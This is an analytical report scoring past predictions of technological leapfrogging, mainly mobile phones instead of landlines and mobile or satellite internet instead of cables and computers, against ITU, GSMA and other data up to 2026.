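# How often predicted technological leapfrogging actually happened

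## What skipping a stage means and how a prediction of it is scored

Technological leapfrogging happens when a late adopter skips a stage, meeting a need with a newer technology without ever building the older one that the first users relied on. A late adopter is a country, firm or population that takes up a technology well after its first users did. The standard example is the mobile phone, which reached many people in poorer countries who had never had a landline. For decades, economists, engineers, companies and governments have predicted that late adopters would skip telephone wires, power grids, bank branches, paper records and factories. Many of those predictions are now old enough to check against what happened.

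Killmer (2023), in *Who leaps first*, used text-mining software to analyze 126 articles on leapfrogging and found that uses of the term varied considerably but shared a core meaning of skipping generations of a product or technology. Some researchers also count cases where the latecomer goes on to become the leader. Others apply the word to shoppers who pass up the current model and wait for the next one. For a prediction about a country, the core meaning is enough, so a country that goes straight to the newer technology has leapfrogged even if richer countries have more of it.

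A country that wires its villages in fifteen years, when an earlier one took sixty, has gone through the old stage faster but hasn't skipped it. *Late development, early adoption*, Lukas Schlogl's essay for the United Nations University's development economics institute, compares this to climbing a ladder faster without skipping rungs. Building the old and new systems side by side isn't leapfrogging either, but it is harder to spot because the new technology's growth looks the same whether or not the old one is also growing. Showing that anyone skipped landlines therefore requires a count of landlines as well as mobile phones.

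### Where the idea comes from

The American economist Thorstein Veblen applied an early version of the argument to Germany in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He held that a borrowing country takes over a technology without the habits and conventions that grew up around it in its country of origin. The borrower gets it "more nearly in the shape of a theoretical principle" and can use it more freely. Veblen called Britain's disadvantage from having gone first "the penalty of taking the lead". *“Agrarians” Versus “Industrializers”*, a history of German resistance to industrialism, takes the phrase from him. Veblen's borrower still adopts the leader's own technology, though, and the things it leaves behind are mostly customs.

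The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron went further in his 1952 essay "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective", which gave its title to his 1962 book. Marx had written that the more industrial country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. Gerschenkron thought this was only half true. Germany did broadly follow England's path, but he argued that backwardness itself could make a country's development "differ fundamentally" from an advanced country's, and not only in speed. In Schlogl's summary, Gerschenkron's latecomers import the most modern machinery and skip steps, with a strong state directing the effort.

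Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, points out that Gerschenkron had in mind latecomers who adopt other people's technology once it is mature enough for them to buy standard equipment for mass production. The innovation economists Carlota Pérez and Luc Soete favored entering earlier. In *Catching up in technology* (1988), they argued that catching up means being in a position to use the temporary "window of opportunity" that opens when one broad family of technologies gives way to another. According to Lee, they reasoned that at this stage nobody yet has the huge plants that keep newcomers out, the knowledge is still fairly easy to get, no firm dominates, and the leaders have their money tied up in the old system.

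Pérez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, adds that weaker players can enter a technology at two points, when it is very new and when it is mature. Entering a mature technology brings thin profits, stagnant markets and little room for improvement, though she thinks it is probably the best way to build a basic industrial platform. Entering at the very beginning is what might let a country catch up.

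### Why arriving late might help, and why it might not

Latecomers can have an economic reason to skip a stage. Suppose the old system costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run, and the new one costs 120 to build and 5 a year to run, over ten years and ignoring interest. A country with neither system would spend 200 on the old one or 170 on the new one, so it picks the new. A country that already has the old system can't recover the 100 it spent building it. It would spend another 100 to keep running that system or 170 to replace it, so it keeps the old. Jan Romein, a Dutch historian writing in the 1930s, noticed something like this in London, which still lit its streets with gas when Amsterdam had switched to electricity. He attributed the difference to London having had street lamps first.

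Leapfrogging also depends on falling prices. Pérez, in *Capitalism, Technology and a Green Global Golden Age* (2016), gives steamships, railways and computers as examples of equipment that gets cheaper as its influence on growth increases. In the calculation above, nobody buys the new system while its ten-year cost is above 200. Between 200 and 100, only the latecomer buys it. Below 100, everybody switches, and the latecomer no longer has an advantage.

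Skipping a stage works better for users of a technology than for its makers. A household can wait until the technology is cheap, but a firm that wants to produce it has to enter early. Lee notes that the technology is then unreliable and expensive, and few people want it yet. He thinks few latecomer firms will take that risk without a subsidy. Predictions about using a technology can therefore fail for different reasons than predictions about making it.

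The main objection to leapfrogging is that new technologies often need the old ones. Pérez, who is optimistic about leapfrogging, accepts that success with a new technology depends on physical, social and technological infrastructure and on competent, demanding local customers, which a country may have built up earlier with mature technologies. Economists call the things a technology needs in order to work well its complements. Electricity, skills and reliable records are examples. In the sum above, if the new system needs a complement that costs 40 and the latecomer doesn't have it, the new route costs 210 and the old one is cheaper again. If the old system needs the same complement, both routes cost 40 more and the difference between them stays the same. Disputes over a particular prediction are therefore usually about which complements the new technology needs and who already has them.

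Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, state the objection more formally. In their model, countries behind the frontier improve faster because adopting is easier than inventing, which they call a "technological advantage to being backward". But this advantage only pulls every country towards the same growth rate as the leaders. How far behind a country settles depends on its schools, management, institutions and credit, and on whether frontier technology suits its firms. They also plot the use of three technologies, each advanced in its day, against income: telegrams per person in 1900, telephone lines per person in 1950 and the share of people online in 2000. They find that all three rise with income, but note that these are correlations. A poorer country can leap without getting ahead of a richer one, but the new technology must reach most people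 there, and low income has tended to go with low use.

### The scoring rules

For scoring, a claim is a single dated prediction by a named person or organization that a newer technology or institution will let late adopters skip an older one. "Africa will leapfrog into the digital age" doesn't qualify because it doesn't name what Africa will skip. A claim with no deadline has 20 years to come true.

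The twenty-year limit for predictions without their own deadline is a judgement. Networks and institutions take a long time to build, so a five-year limit would count many sound predictions as failures, and with no limit a prediction could never fail. As of December 2026, any prediction made since the end of 2006 without its own deadline is therefore still open.

| Verdict | What has to hold |
|---|---|
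| Came true | By the deadline the new technology served most of the people concerned, and the old stage stayed small |
| Partly | The new technology spread, but the old stage grew too; or it worked only in some of the places or functions claimed |
| Did not | The new technology failed to spread |
| Too early | The deadline lies ahead |

"Most" means more than half. "Small" has no single percentage, because phone lines per household and factory jobs per worker aren't on the same scale. The natural comparison is with the level the old stage reached in the countries that adopted it early. A prediction is also scored on the replacement its author named. If a different technology does the job instead, the country may well have leapfrogged, but the prediction was wrong.

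Some claims concern a whole path of development, such as growing rich without factories or on much less energy than rich countries once used. Such a claim is correct if the country reached the promised income without the usual level of industry or energy use, which counting users can't show. A prediction of growth without factories can fail because the country industrialized as it grew rich, or because it stayed poor and built few factories. The second outcome is easily mistaken for skipping industry, but it doesn't count because the country never reached the promised income.

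Benefits get a separate entry because a single score would mix up whether the technology arrived with whether it helped. People who predict a leap usually expect better schooling, higher incomes or cleaner air to follow. Killmer quotes a warning from Davison and colleagues, writing in 2000, that "leapfrogging alone does not guarantee, or even encourage, prosperity." Schlogl reports a stronger version from the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that firms in rich countries develop machines to save routine labour because it is scarce there. The same machines may spread to poor countries, where routine labour is abundant, and do harm.

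### An invented claim, scored

Suppose that in 1995 the communications minister of an imaginary country announces that its villages will get television by satellite dish and will never need cable. The claim has an author, a date, an old stage (cable) and a replacement (the dish). It has no deadline, so we give it until 2015. It covers 5 million rural households. Suppose also that cable reached 65 percent of households at its peak in the countries that adopted it early.

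In 2015, 3.1 million of the rural households had a dish and 400,000 had cable. Penetration, the share of households that have the technology, was 62 percent for the dish and 8 percent for cable, so the claim came true.

Different numbers would change the verdict. If 2.2 million households (44 percent) also have cable, the verdict drops to "partly", however many dishes there are, because the country built both systems. The verdict is also "partly" if only 1.4 million households have dishes and nearly all of them are in two provinces with reliable electricity. In that case, dishes reached 70 percent of the 2 million households in those provinces but few households elsewhere, and the minister's claim had included the other provinces. If there are 300,000 dishes and no cable, the claim did not come true, because the villages went without television as well as cable.

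If the minister had named 2040 as the year, the verdict would be "too early" even if most roofs had a dish today, because the cable companies might still come before then.

The minister also promised that televised lessons would raise the share of rural children finishing secondary school from 30 to 60 percent. By 2015 the share is 34 percent. The entry for the first case is then "came true, benefit did not follow."

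### Finding the claims

Archives are one of a few kinds of places where old predictions survive. Elon University's *About Imagining the Internet* describes a database of more than 4,000 predictions about the internet that technologists, pundits and others made in the early 1990s. The same project ran dozens of expert surveys with Pew Research from 2004 onwards and collected predictions from the public through its website between 2004 and 2013. Such a collection is useful because the predictions were recorded before the outcome, so their wording has not been revised to fit it. But the database covers only the internet, and Elon's overview describes the sorts of people who made the predictions without explaining how the predictions were chosen. A success rate calculated from the database therefore might not hold for other predictions.

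Official targets are easier to score because a government plan usually includes a number and a year. But a target is partly an attempt to make something happen, and ministries have reasons to aim high. Energy agencies and consultancies also publish scenarios with numbers, but they often present each scenario as one of several possible futures, so it takes some care to find the one they actually expected.

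The more serious trouble is memory. Take 100 claims of which 30 came true. Suppose later writers keep repeating 24 of the 30 hits and only 14 of the 70 misses. Anyone who collects claims from those writers will find 38 of them, 24 correct, and conclude that such predictions come true 63 percent of the time. The real base rate, the share of all similar past predictions that came true, is 30 percent. Nobody in this story has lied or even been careless. A hit becomes an example in the next speech, while a miss mostly just stops coming up. (A list of famously foolish forecasts has the same defect in the other direction.)

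Research on leapfrogging is open to the same problem. Lee reports a common finding from studies of industries, many of them in East Asia: latecomers that caught up with the leaders tended to skip stages or take their own path. Because this finding covers only latecomers that succeeded, it can't show how often leapfrogging works. That would also require data on the firms that tried it and failed. Lee is clear that the strategy is risky and doesn't by itself guarantee overtaking the leaders, but a reader who remembers only the successful cases will overestimate how often it works.

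If researchers collect every leapfrogging claim in a document or archive before checking how any turned out, they remove the part of the bias that comes from hindsight. Their sample will still miss predictions that nobody wrote down and favor prominent people, whose words archives tend to keep.

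## Mobile phones instead of landlines

In 1996 about two-thirds of the world's households had no telephone, and getting one normally meant waiting for the phone company to run a wire to the house. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, measured progress in main telephone lines per 100 people. ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Report 1998* (1998) put Cambodia at 0.07 and Monaco at 99. A quarter of ITU's member states hadn't reached one line per 100 people, and countries that had reached it took another 50 years, on average, to reach 50 lines, which ITU regarded as a highly developed network.

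### The predictions

In his 1994 book *The Information Superhighway Illustrated*, Bill Eager, who wrote popular guides to the internet, predicted that many poorer countries would take up new technologies, "even leapfrogging some older communications systems". He wrote that satellites and wireless links would let them connect cities or regions "without the expense or time involved in installing hardwire connections". The passage is in Elon University's database of early internet predictions.

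Elon University also recorded a 1995 *Wired* column by Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of MIT's Media Lab. He wrote that developing nations would "leapfrog the telecommunications infrastructures of the First World" and become "more wired (and wireless)". He also thought the divide between digital haves and have-nots would depend less on race or wealth and more, if anything, on age. Neither man set a deadline, so Eager's prediction is treated as due in 2014 and Negroponte's in 2015.

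The trend was already visible when they wrote. The forecasting firm TFI reported in 1995 that the number of mobile subscribers outside the United States, Canada and Western Europe had grown from 3.1 million in 1991 to 14 million in 1994, faster than in those rich countries. In Cambodia, mobile service arrived in late 1992 and overtook the landline network within a year. Civil war had wrecked much of the old network, and land mines made it dangerous to lay a new one.

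Official forecasters were more cautious. In March 1998 ITU wrote that cost was the main obstacle to mobile phones for first-time users in developing countries. It was more hopeful about the "wireless local loop", a cheaper system that uses radio only for the last stretch of the line to a fixed home phone. ITU's *Global Telecommunication Development Trends* (1998) included a forecast of around 5 million subscribers to such systems by 2000. Ordinary mobile networks had an estimated 450 million subscribers by then, according to ITU's *Bright Future for Cellular Mobile* (2000).

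Within eighteen months the agency had become more optimistic. ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Report 1999* called "leaping straight to wireless" a viable option for countries with few landlines. It also forecast that mobile subscribers would outnumber fixed lines worldwide towards the end of the 2000s, or sooner if prices fell. In June 2000 ITU (2000) moved that date up to the middle of the decade. The technology writer Kevin Kelly dated the actual crossover to about October 2001, in *The Myth of Leapfrogging*, a 2006 essay on his blog, The Technium.

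Companies' forecasts were also too low. In a table of forecasts from 1991 and 1992 that ITU compiled, Motorola expected 100 million mobile subscribers worldwide by 2000, less than a quarter of the real number. Another firm expected the market to grow 15 percent a year, but it grew almost 49 percent. ITU's head of operations analysis, Tim Kelly (a different Kelly), wrote in *Forecasting the mobile communications market* that forecasters had "consistently underestimated" the market. He thought this was partly because they struggled to model substitution. Most mobile users at the time also had a landline, and it was hard to tell how many future customers would buy a mobile as their first phone.

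The forecast that mobile subscribers would outnumber landlines is not a leapfrogging claim, although people often cite this crossover as evidence of leapfrogging. At the end of 1998, only Cambodia and Finland had more mobile subscribers than landlines, and Finland had built its landlines long before it added mobile phones.

### What happened to landlines

UNCTAD's *Leapfrogging* (2018), a policy brief from the United Nations trade and development body, compares subscriptions in seven African and Asian countries.

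| Subscriptions per 100 people | Fixed, 2000 | Fixed, 2017 | Mobile, 2000 | Mobile, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambia | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 139.2 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 130.7 |
| Ghana | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 127.5 |
| Nepal | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 123.2 |
| Timor-Leste | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 119.3 |
| Cambodia | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 116.0 |
| Mali | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 112.4 |

Timor-Leste's earlier figures are from 2003, and the later ones for Gambia and Mali are from 2016. None of the seven ever had an extensive landline network. UNCTAD chose them as examples of success, so the average for all developing countries is a better test. In 2017 that average was 98.7 mobile subscriptions and 8 landlines per 100 people.

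Worldwide, landlines peaked at 19 per 100 people in 2006, and their number has recently been falling by 3 percent a year, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025). That average includes rich countries, so the peak for developing countries as a group was lower. Some built more landlines than others. Sri Lanka, for example, still had 9.7 per 100 people in 2024, alongside 141.2 mobile connections, Hiru News reported.

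By 2025 there were 112 mobile subscriptions per 100 people worldwide. Africa had 92, and low-income countries had 70, half the level of high-income countries.

### Subscriptions are not people

A country can have more than 100 mobile subscriptions per 100 people because many people hold several, often to get cheaper calls on different networks, and some subscriptions belong to machines. A prepaid account also counts if anyone has used it in the past three months, according to Our World in Data's *Mobile cellular subscriptions (per 100 people)* (2026), so a recently discarded SIM card can still be in the total. World Report Now's *Mobile subscriptions by country* lists Fiji at 574 subscriptions per 100 people.

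Landline subscriptions, by contrast, understate the number of users because a whole household shares one. Eight landlines per 100 people might serve 40 people if households have five members. Comparing subscriptions therefore exaggerates the gap between mobile and landline access, though not by enough to change the result in the table above.

Surveys of phone ownership give a less optimistic picture. ITU (2026) estimates that 84 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. The share is above 95 percent in high-income countries and 57 percent in low-income countries.

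These figures can be used to make a rough estimate of phone owners from subscriptions. If seven in ten people in low-income countries are at least 10 years old, and 57 percent of those people own a phone, there are about 40 owners per 100 inhabitants. With 70 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, that is about 1.75 subscriptions per owner. At the same ratio, the 98.7 subscriptions per 100 people in developing countries in 2017 would mean about 56 owners per 100 people, and Mali's 112.4 would mean about 64. Both estimates are more than half of the total population, including young children. In today's low-income countries, owners are a majority of people aged 10 and over but not of the total population.

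### Kevin Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly accepted that mobile phones were booming and denied that anybody was skipping landlines. In China and India, he pointed out in 2006, landlines were growing too, only more slowly. He suggested that mobile phones got people used to calling and so increased demand for landlines, and that anyone who wanted to go online still needed a wire. "There is simply no evidence for the 'skipping over' part," he wrote. He could find only one certain fall in landlines anywhere, in Chile in 2003. (There had been at least one other. Inter Press Service reported that landline subscribers in Venezuela fell in 1998 as people chose mobile phones instead.)

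His timing was unlucky, since landlines peaked in 2006. In 2008 he wrote in *Why Leapfrogging is Rare* that landlines "are not disappearing", but worldwide penetration had already peaked.

Kelly predicted that poorer countries would not skip the landline stage, so the scoring rules are reversed. He would be right only if landlines in those countries had kept growing towards the levels rich countries had reached, and twenty years after the first essay they have not.

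He looked at whether the number of landlines was growing and not at how many there were, which weakens his argument. In Nepal, landlines nearly tripled between 2000 and 2017, but only from 1.1 to 2.9 per 100 people. China supports his argument better because it built large numbers of landlines alongside its mobile networks. He was also right that people would want wires for bandwidth, at least in countries that could afford them.

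The 2008 essay has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on landlines. Kelly quoted World Bank figures, reported in *The Economist*, on technologies that had reached 5 percent of a national market. In rich countries 23 of 28 (82 percent) went on to pass 50 percent, compared with 6 of 67 (9 percent) in developing countries. Some of the other 61 may only have needed more time, and the World Bank's data were incomplete, but these problems probably don't account for the whole difference. A new technology that stalls at 10 percent hasn't replaced anything. *The Economist* called mobile phones "a prominent exception" to the rule that countries without the old technologies struggle with the new ones.

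### Why mobile phones spread

Mobile companies could sell to the many people who wanted a phone but had no landline. In 1996 there were 42 million names on waiting lists for landlines worldwide. Unmet demand was much larger, because many people who wanted a phone had never joined a list. ITU estimated that almost 800 million households could afford a sensibly priced phone, but only about 500 million had one.

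The old phone companies' failure to serve these people had little to do with the people's poverty. A landline network costs a lot to build before it has any customers, and a second network in the same streets is rarely profitable, so in most countries the state ran the only one. Brookings' *Advancing Technological Diffusion in Developing Countries*, a summary of a 2014 meeting of development experts, attributes the shortage of landlines to these state monopolies, because poor and badly governed states provided too few lines. Mobile networks have some of the same economic features, but to a much smaller degree.

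The first difference is the cost of adding a user. Much of the cost of a landline lies in its last few hundred meters, where workers have to get permission, dig up the street and lay a wire that serves one building. A radio mast covers everyone in range. Suppose, with invented figures, that each wire costs $1,000 and a mast costs $200,000. Wires are cheaper for 100 customers, because the mast would cost $2,000 per customer, but with 1,000 customers the mast costs only $200 each. The company also risks less with a mast, because if one customer stops paying, the mast still serves the neighbors, whereas a wire to that customer's house earns nothing.

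Mobile phone masts also go up quickly. The ITU wrote in 2000 that a new operator could be running within a few months. Landlines had taken an average of 21 years to grow from one per 100 people to ten.

The second difference is that governments let private companies compete. Regulators had thought of mobile phones as a niche service for the well-off, so they often licensed several mobile operators while leaving the landline monopoly in place. The number of countries allowing competition in mobile service rose from 28 in 1993 to 103 by the start of 2000. Even Cambodia had five mobile companies, all with foreign investors. Tim Kelly linked a surge in growth in the Philippines to new licenses and the lower prices that followed. But the number of competitors can't be the whole explanation. Finland led the world in mobile phones with essentially two operators until 1998, while Sweden had three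 and Britain four.

Prepaid credit brought mobile phones to people whom no company would trust with a monthly bill, which competition by itself would not have done. A customer who pays before calling can't run up a debt, so the company doesn't need to check their income or bank account. According to ITU, the introduction of prepaid service in Portugal in 1995 set off an explosion in demand, and by 2000 prepaid customers were more than half of all users in Mexico and South Africa. Millicom, which had invested in over two dozen mobile companies in developing countries, told its shareholders that prepaid customers in Africa "would previously have been denied credit facilities" (quoted in ITU's *Electronic Bibliography*, 1999). Mexico also switched from charging people for the calls they received to charging only the caller, and mobile use rose sharply.

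The first mobile phones of the 1980s were so heavy and used so much power that people mostly kept them in cars. Phones later became light and cheap, partly because so many countries adopted the digital standard GSM that manufacturers could make the same equipment for all of them. People who still couldn't afford a phone could share one. In Bangladesh, Grameen Phone sold handsets and connections to villagers, who charged their neighbors by the minute. Using a phone also took almost no training, and the participants in the Brookings meeting thought technologies that required few prior skills had the best chance of spreading.

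Like mobile phones, satellite phones came from private companies and needed no wire to the home, and they could reach places that no mast covered. ITU reported in 1998 that the planned systems would cost between $2.2 billion and $9 billion each to deploy and maintain, with handsets at $700 to $2,500 and calls at $1 to $3 a minute. Many people without a phone could not afford one of these handsets, which cost more than they earned in a year. Two of the companies, Iridium and ICO, filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

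### What countries still had to build

A mobile call travels by radio only as far as the nearest mast, and from there it usually needs a cable or another fixed link to reach the rest of the network. The ITU noted in 1999 that mobile companies could expand fast partly because they used the existing landline network to connect their masts. Mobile phones thus replaced the wire to each home, which was the expensive part, but not the backbone between towns. Countries that neglected the backbone later faced high bandwidth prices. The *Economist* article that Kevin Kelly quoted in 2008 reported that call centers in Kenya were paying more than ten times as much for bandwidth as their competitors in India, which had better fiber-optic cables.

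Mobile phones also need more electricity at the user's end than landlines did. A traditional landline phone draws its power from the exchange through the phone line, so it works in a house without electricity. A mobile phone needs charging, and its mast needs power day and night. The World Economic Forum's *Can developing countries skip the landline?* repeats a World Bank argument that mobile phones are not much use without a reliable electricity supply. Data from Mali suggest that this is too strong, since mobile phones spread there while much of the population had no electricity at home. People can charge a battery that lasts for days at a shop or in the next village, but the operator has to bring power to the mast.

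Operators have built enough masts for 97 percent of the world's people to live within reach of at least a 3G signal. But each new generation of equipment requires more building. In 2026, the newest networks, 5G, reach 86 percent of people in high-income countries but only 4 percent in low-income ones.

### The verdicts

Eager's prediction partly came true. Radio spared poorer countries the cost of wiring every home. But Eager had also named satellites, and he had written about connecting cities and regions, which still required cables.

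Negroponte's prediction did better, partly because it was vaguer. By his deadline or soon after it, most people in developing countries probably had a mobile phone, and landlines were still far less common than in rich countries. This judgment assumes that "telecommunications infrastructures" means the network that reaches customers. If the term includes the cables between cities, his rating also drops to "partly". If "more wired" meant ahead of rich countries, he was wrong about that.

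He was also wrong about wealth. In 2026, internet use is 61 percentage points higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, while the gap between people aged 15 to 24 and everyone else is 12 points.

The last two rows of the table are forecasts about phones that did not predict leapfrogging, so they stay out of the base rate.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eager, 1994: satellite and wireless links will replace wires between cities and regions | 2014 | Partly |
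| Negroponte, 1995: developing nations will leapfrog rich countries' telecommunications | 2015 | Came true; benefit did not follow |
| ITU, 1999: mobile subscribers will outnumber landlines worldwide towards the end of the 2000s | 2009 | Not a leapfrogging claim; happened about eight years early |
| Kevin Kelly, 2006: countries will not skip landlines | 2026 | Not a leapfrogging claim; wrong for most developing countries |

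## Wireless internet and phones instead of cables and computers

In the mid-1990s, going online usually took a personal computer, a modem and a telephone line. Uimonen, a researcher at the United Nations Research Institute for Social Development, wrote in 1997 that a computer and modem cost about $2,000, or two years' average income in developing countries. According to figures she cited, 3.1 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 0.0002 percent in low-income ones. Optimists about mobile phones often expected developing countries to leapfrog here too, with wireless links bringing the internet to homes without cables and phones eventually doing the work of computers.

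### What people predicted in the 1990s

Down To Earth (1995), an Indian environmental magazine, quoted Peter Knight, a communications specialist at the World Bank, as saying that Africa's lack of copper wiring was in a sense an advantage because countries could go straight to fiber optics and wireless. If they did it right, he said, they could "overnight" be close to "the leading edge". The blog post oAfrica's *Predictions of the African Internet, 1994-1998* later summarized what seems to be the same prediction, from a November 1995 *New York Times* article, as "overnight connectivity". That summary omits the condition that countries do it right, and it implies that people would be online, which Knight had not quite said.

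At a conference in Boston in March 1999, Nicholas Negroponte said that e-commerce would spread "with more speed and greater innovation in the developing world" (*Developing Countries To Spur Innovation In E-Commerce, Says Negroponte*, Internet News, 1999). He expected much of the internet's growth to come from developing countries and thought most market researchers were underestimating it. He also recalled predicting, six years earlier, that a billion people would be online by the end of 2000.

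The actual number in 2000 was about 400 million, and the billionth user came online around 2005. But Negroponte was right about where the growth would come from. By the end of the 2000s, most internet users lived in developing countries. Bill Gates's prediction was too low. Uimonen reports that in February 1997 Gates predicted as many as 500 million users within ten years, and by 2007 there were well over a billion.

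Uimonen herself doubted that poorer countries would leapfrog. She argued that most of their people would never afford a personal computer, and that governments should give up on individual access and pay for shared connections in places such as post offices and community centers. She was largely right about computers, but she assumed that people needed one to go online, and a few years later they could use a phone instead.

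### One Laptop per Child

To make computers more affordable, Negroponte announced a $100 laptop in 2005. Governments would buy it in bulk for schoolchildren, and he talked of shipping at least 100 million within a few years. The project, One Laptop per Child, delivered roughly 3 million over the following decade, and the early machines cost nearly $200 each.

Peru bought more of these laptops than any other country. In *Technology and Child Development* (2017), Julian Cristia, Pablo Ibarrarán and colleagues report a randomized trial in 318 of its rural primary schools, only some of which received laptops. The program raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more both at school and at home. After 15 months, the researchers found no effect on mathematics or language test scores and only some evidence of better general reasoning skills. Few of the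 schools had an internet connection, so most of the children were still offline.

Fifteen months is a short time for a change in schooling to affect test scores, so *Laptops in the Long Run*, a follow-up by Santiago Cueto, Diether Beuermann and colleagues, tracked 531 schools and their pupils for ten years. Children in the laptop schools became better at using computers, but they were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enter university. There were signs that slightly fewer moved up a grade on time. Teachers received some training, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class.

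One Laptop per Child didn't try to skip a stage, though people often list it among the failures of leapfrogging. Negroponte wanted poor children to have the same kind of device that richer children already had, only sooner and more cheaply. This report therefore leaves his target out of the base rate, although he missed it by about 97 percent. The trial is still useful evidence about complements, because cheap hardware did very little for learning without trained teachers or an internet connection.

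### WiMAX and Loon

WiMAX was a wireless standard that could carry broadband for several kilometers from a single mast. The WiMAX Forum, the industry group behind it, promoted it as an alternative to cable and telephone-line broadband, and companies saw countries with few lines as an obvious market. In 2008 the forum forecast more than 133 million users worldwide by 2012, but the actual number was in the low tens of millions.

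Poorer countries did get wireless broadband, but through LTE, a competing standard, rather than WiMAX, the technology the forum had named. Most mobile companies already ran networks from the same family of standards as LTE, so they could upgrade to it in steps and keep their existing customers. Phone makers followed the larger market, which made LTE phones cheaper and left WiMAX with few devices. Sprint, the American company that had invested most heavily in WiMAX, finished closing its WiMAX network in 2016.

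Google announced Project Loon in June 2013 for places that had no masts. Balloons about 20 kilometers up would drift on the wind and relay signals to phones on the ground. Loon restored some service after disasters in Peru and Puerto Rico, and in July 2020 it opened its first commercial service, in Kenya, with about 35 balloons. Its parent company closed the project in January 2021 because it had not found a way to cut costs enough. Loon's potential market had also been shrinking. The share of Africans without mobile broadband coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, and those still uncovered were probably among the poorest and most scattered.

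### Satellite internet in Africa

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has lasted longer. It opened in Nigeria in 2023 and now operates in 30 African countries (WardheerNews, *Starlink's expansion across 30 African countries sparks debate over digital sovereignty*, 2026). Customers buy a small dish that needs power and a clear view of the sky, but no mast or cable nearby.

Estimates of the number of Starlink customers in Africa vary, partly because few African regulators publish figures (TechCabal, *Why Africa’s telcos are embracing Starlink instead of fighting it*). Space in Africa's *Starlink Expands to 26 African Markets* gives about 300,000 in June 2026, with 64 percent of them in Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Zambia. The testing company Ookla put the number of users at about half a million by the end of 2025, Extensia (2026) reported. Even if half a million dishes each served ten people,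 they would reach 5 million people, or about a third of 1 percent of Africa's population. Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 (Baburajan, 2026, *Starlink Subscribers Reach 13.6 Million as US Upload Speeds Jump 42%*).

Market shares can make Starlink look bigger than it is. Forrester (2026) reported in *Nigeria* that Starlink had 91,991 subscribers in the country at the end of 2025, which made it the second-largest internet service provider, with 26 percent of the market. But all of Nigeria's internet service providers together had only 352,006 subscribers, in a country of more than 200 million people. Nearly everyone else who goes online there uses a mobile network.

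Price is one obstacle for Starlink. In Kenya, its standard kit has fallen from about 89,000 shillings to between 29,999 and 39,500 (roughly $230 to $305), according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Starlink still had only 27,616 subscribers there in June 2026, a 1 percent share. Where wires are scarce or expensive, it can be the cheaper choice. TechCabal Insights' *Who Owns Africa's Sky?* found that Starlink was cheaper than the leading providers in five of 12 African markets in January 2025. The Guardian Nigeria's *Starlink outpaces terrestrial ISPs in 22 African markets* lists Ghana and Zimbabwe as countries where Starlink costs less than local providers, and Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda as countries where fiber costs less than Starlink.

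Capacity also limits satellite internet. Customers in the same area share the satellites overhead, so a crowded district can use up what is available. Starlink stopped taking new customers in seven Kenyan counties in July 2026 for this reason (Ndege, *Starlink limits new signups as Kenya network reaches capacity*, 2026). Governments can also stop the service. Senegal suspended Starlink's license in September, according to Haberler's *Starlink Afrika'da 30 pazara ulaştı, bazı ülkeler faaliyetlerine kısıtlama getirdi* (2026).

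In August 2026 the mobile company Airtel began connecting ordinary phones to Starlink's satellites in the Democratic Republic of Congo, without a dish. Customers need a compatible 4G Android phone and an eligible data bundle, and the service handles text messages and light apps such as WhatsApp (Orucho, 2026, *Starlink’s direct-to-phone model connects Africa*). It extends the reach of a phone network but does not replace home broadband.

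### Covered but not online

ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. In poorer countries, it has mostly come by phone. Mobile networks supplied 84 percent of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. But ITU estimates that only 32 percent of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 93 percent in high-income ones. Its estimate for low-income countries was 23 percent a year earlier, though much of the increase may come from revised data, because ITU recalculates its estimates every year.

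In GSMA's 2026 figures, 3.1 billion of the 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet live where there is a mobile broadband network. GSMA calls this difference between coverage and use the usage gap, and it is especially large in Africa. Networks there cover 92 percent of people, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. In January 1998, by oAfrica's summary, the *New York Times* published a prediction that everyone in Africa would soon live within five miles of an internet access point. That has very nearly happened, though most Africans still don't use the internet.

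In GSMA's surveys, the biggest barrier is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-capable phones cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of a month's income, and 76 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. That is far less than the two years' income a computer cost in 1997, but still a lot for a family with no savings.

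The price of basic smartphones has also risen sharply. Memory prices more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 as AI data centers bought up supply. GSMA had calculated that almost 1.6 billion more people could afford a smartphone if it cost $30, but it now considers that price unachievable. GSMA represents mobile operators, which have an interest in blaming the price of phones rather than their own charges. ITU's figures suggest that both matter. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income, three times the usual target of 2 percent.

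### What a phone-only user can do

Someone with a smartphone and no computer can send messages, make video calls, look things up, pay bills and sell goods through a chat app. Writing a long report, building a spreadsheet, developing software or comparing several documents is much harder on a phone's small screen. *The Emerging Mobile Internet Underclass* (Napoli and Obar, 2014) argues that phones are worse than computers for creating content and searching in depth, and that mobile networks and apps offer a narrower, less open internet. It warns governments against treating a phone as an adequate substitute for a computer.

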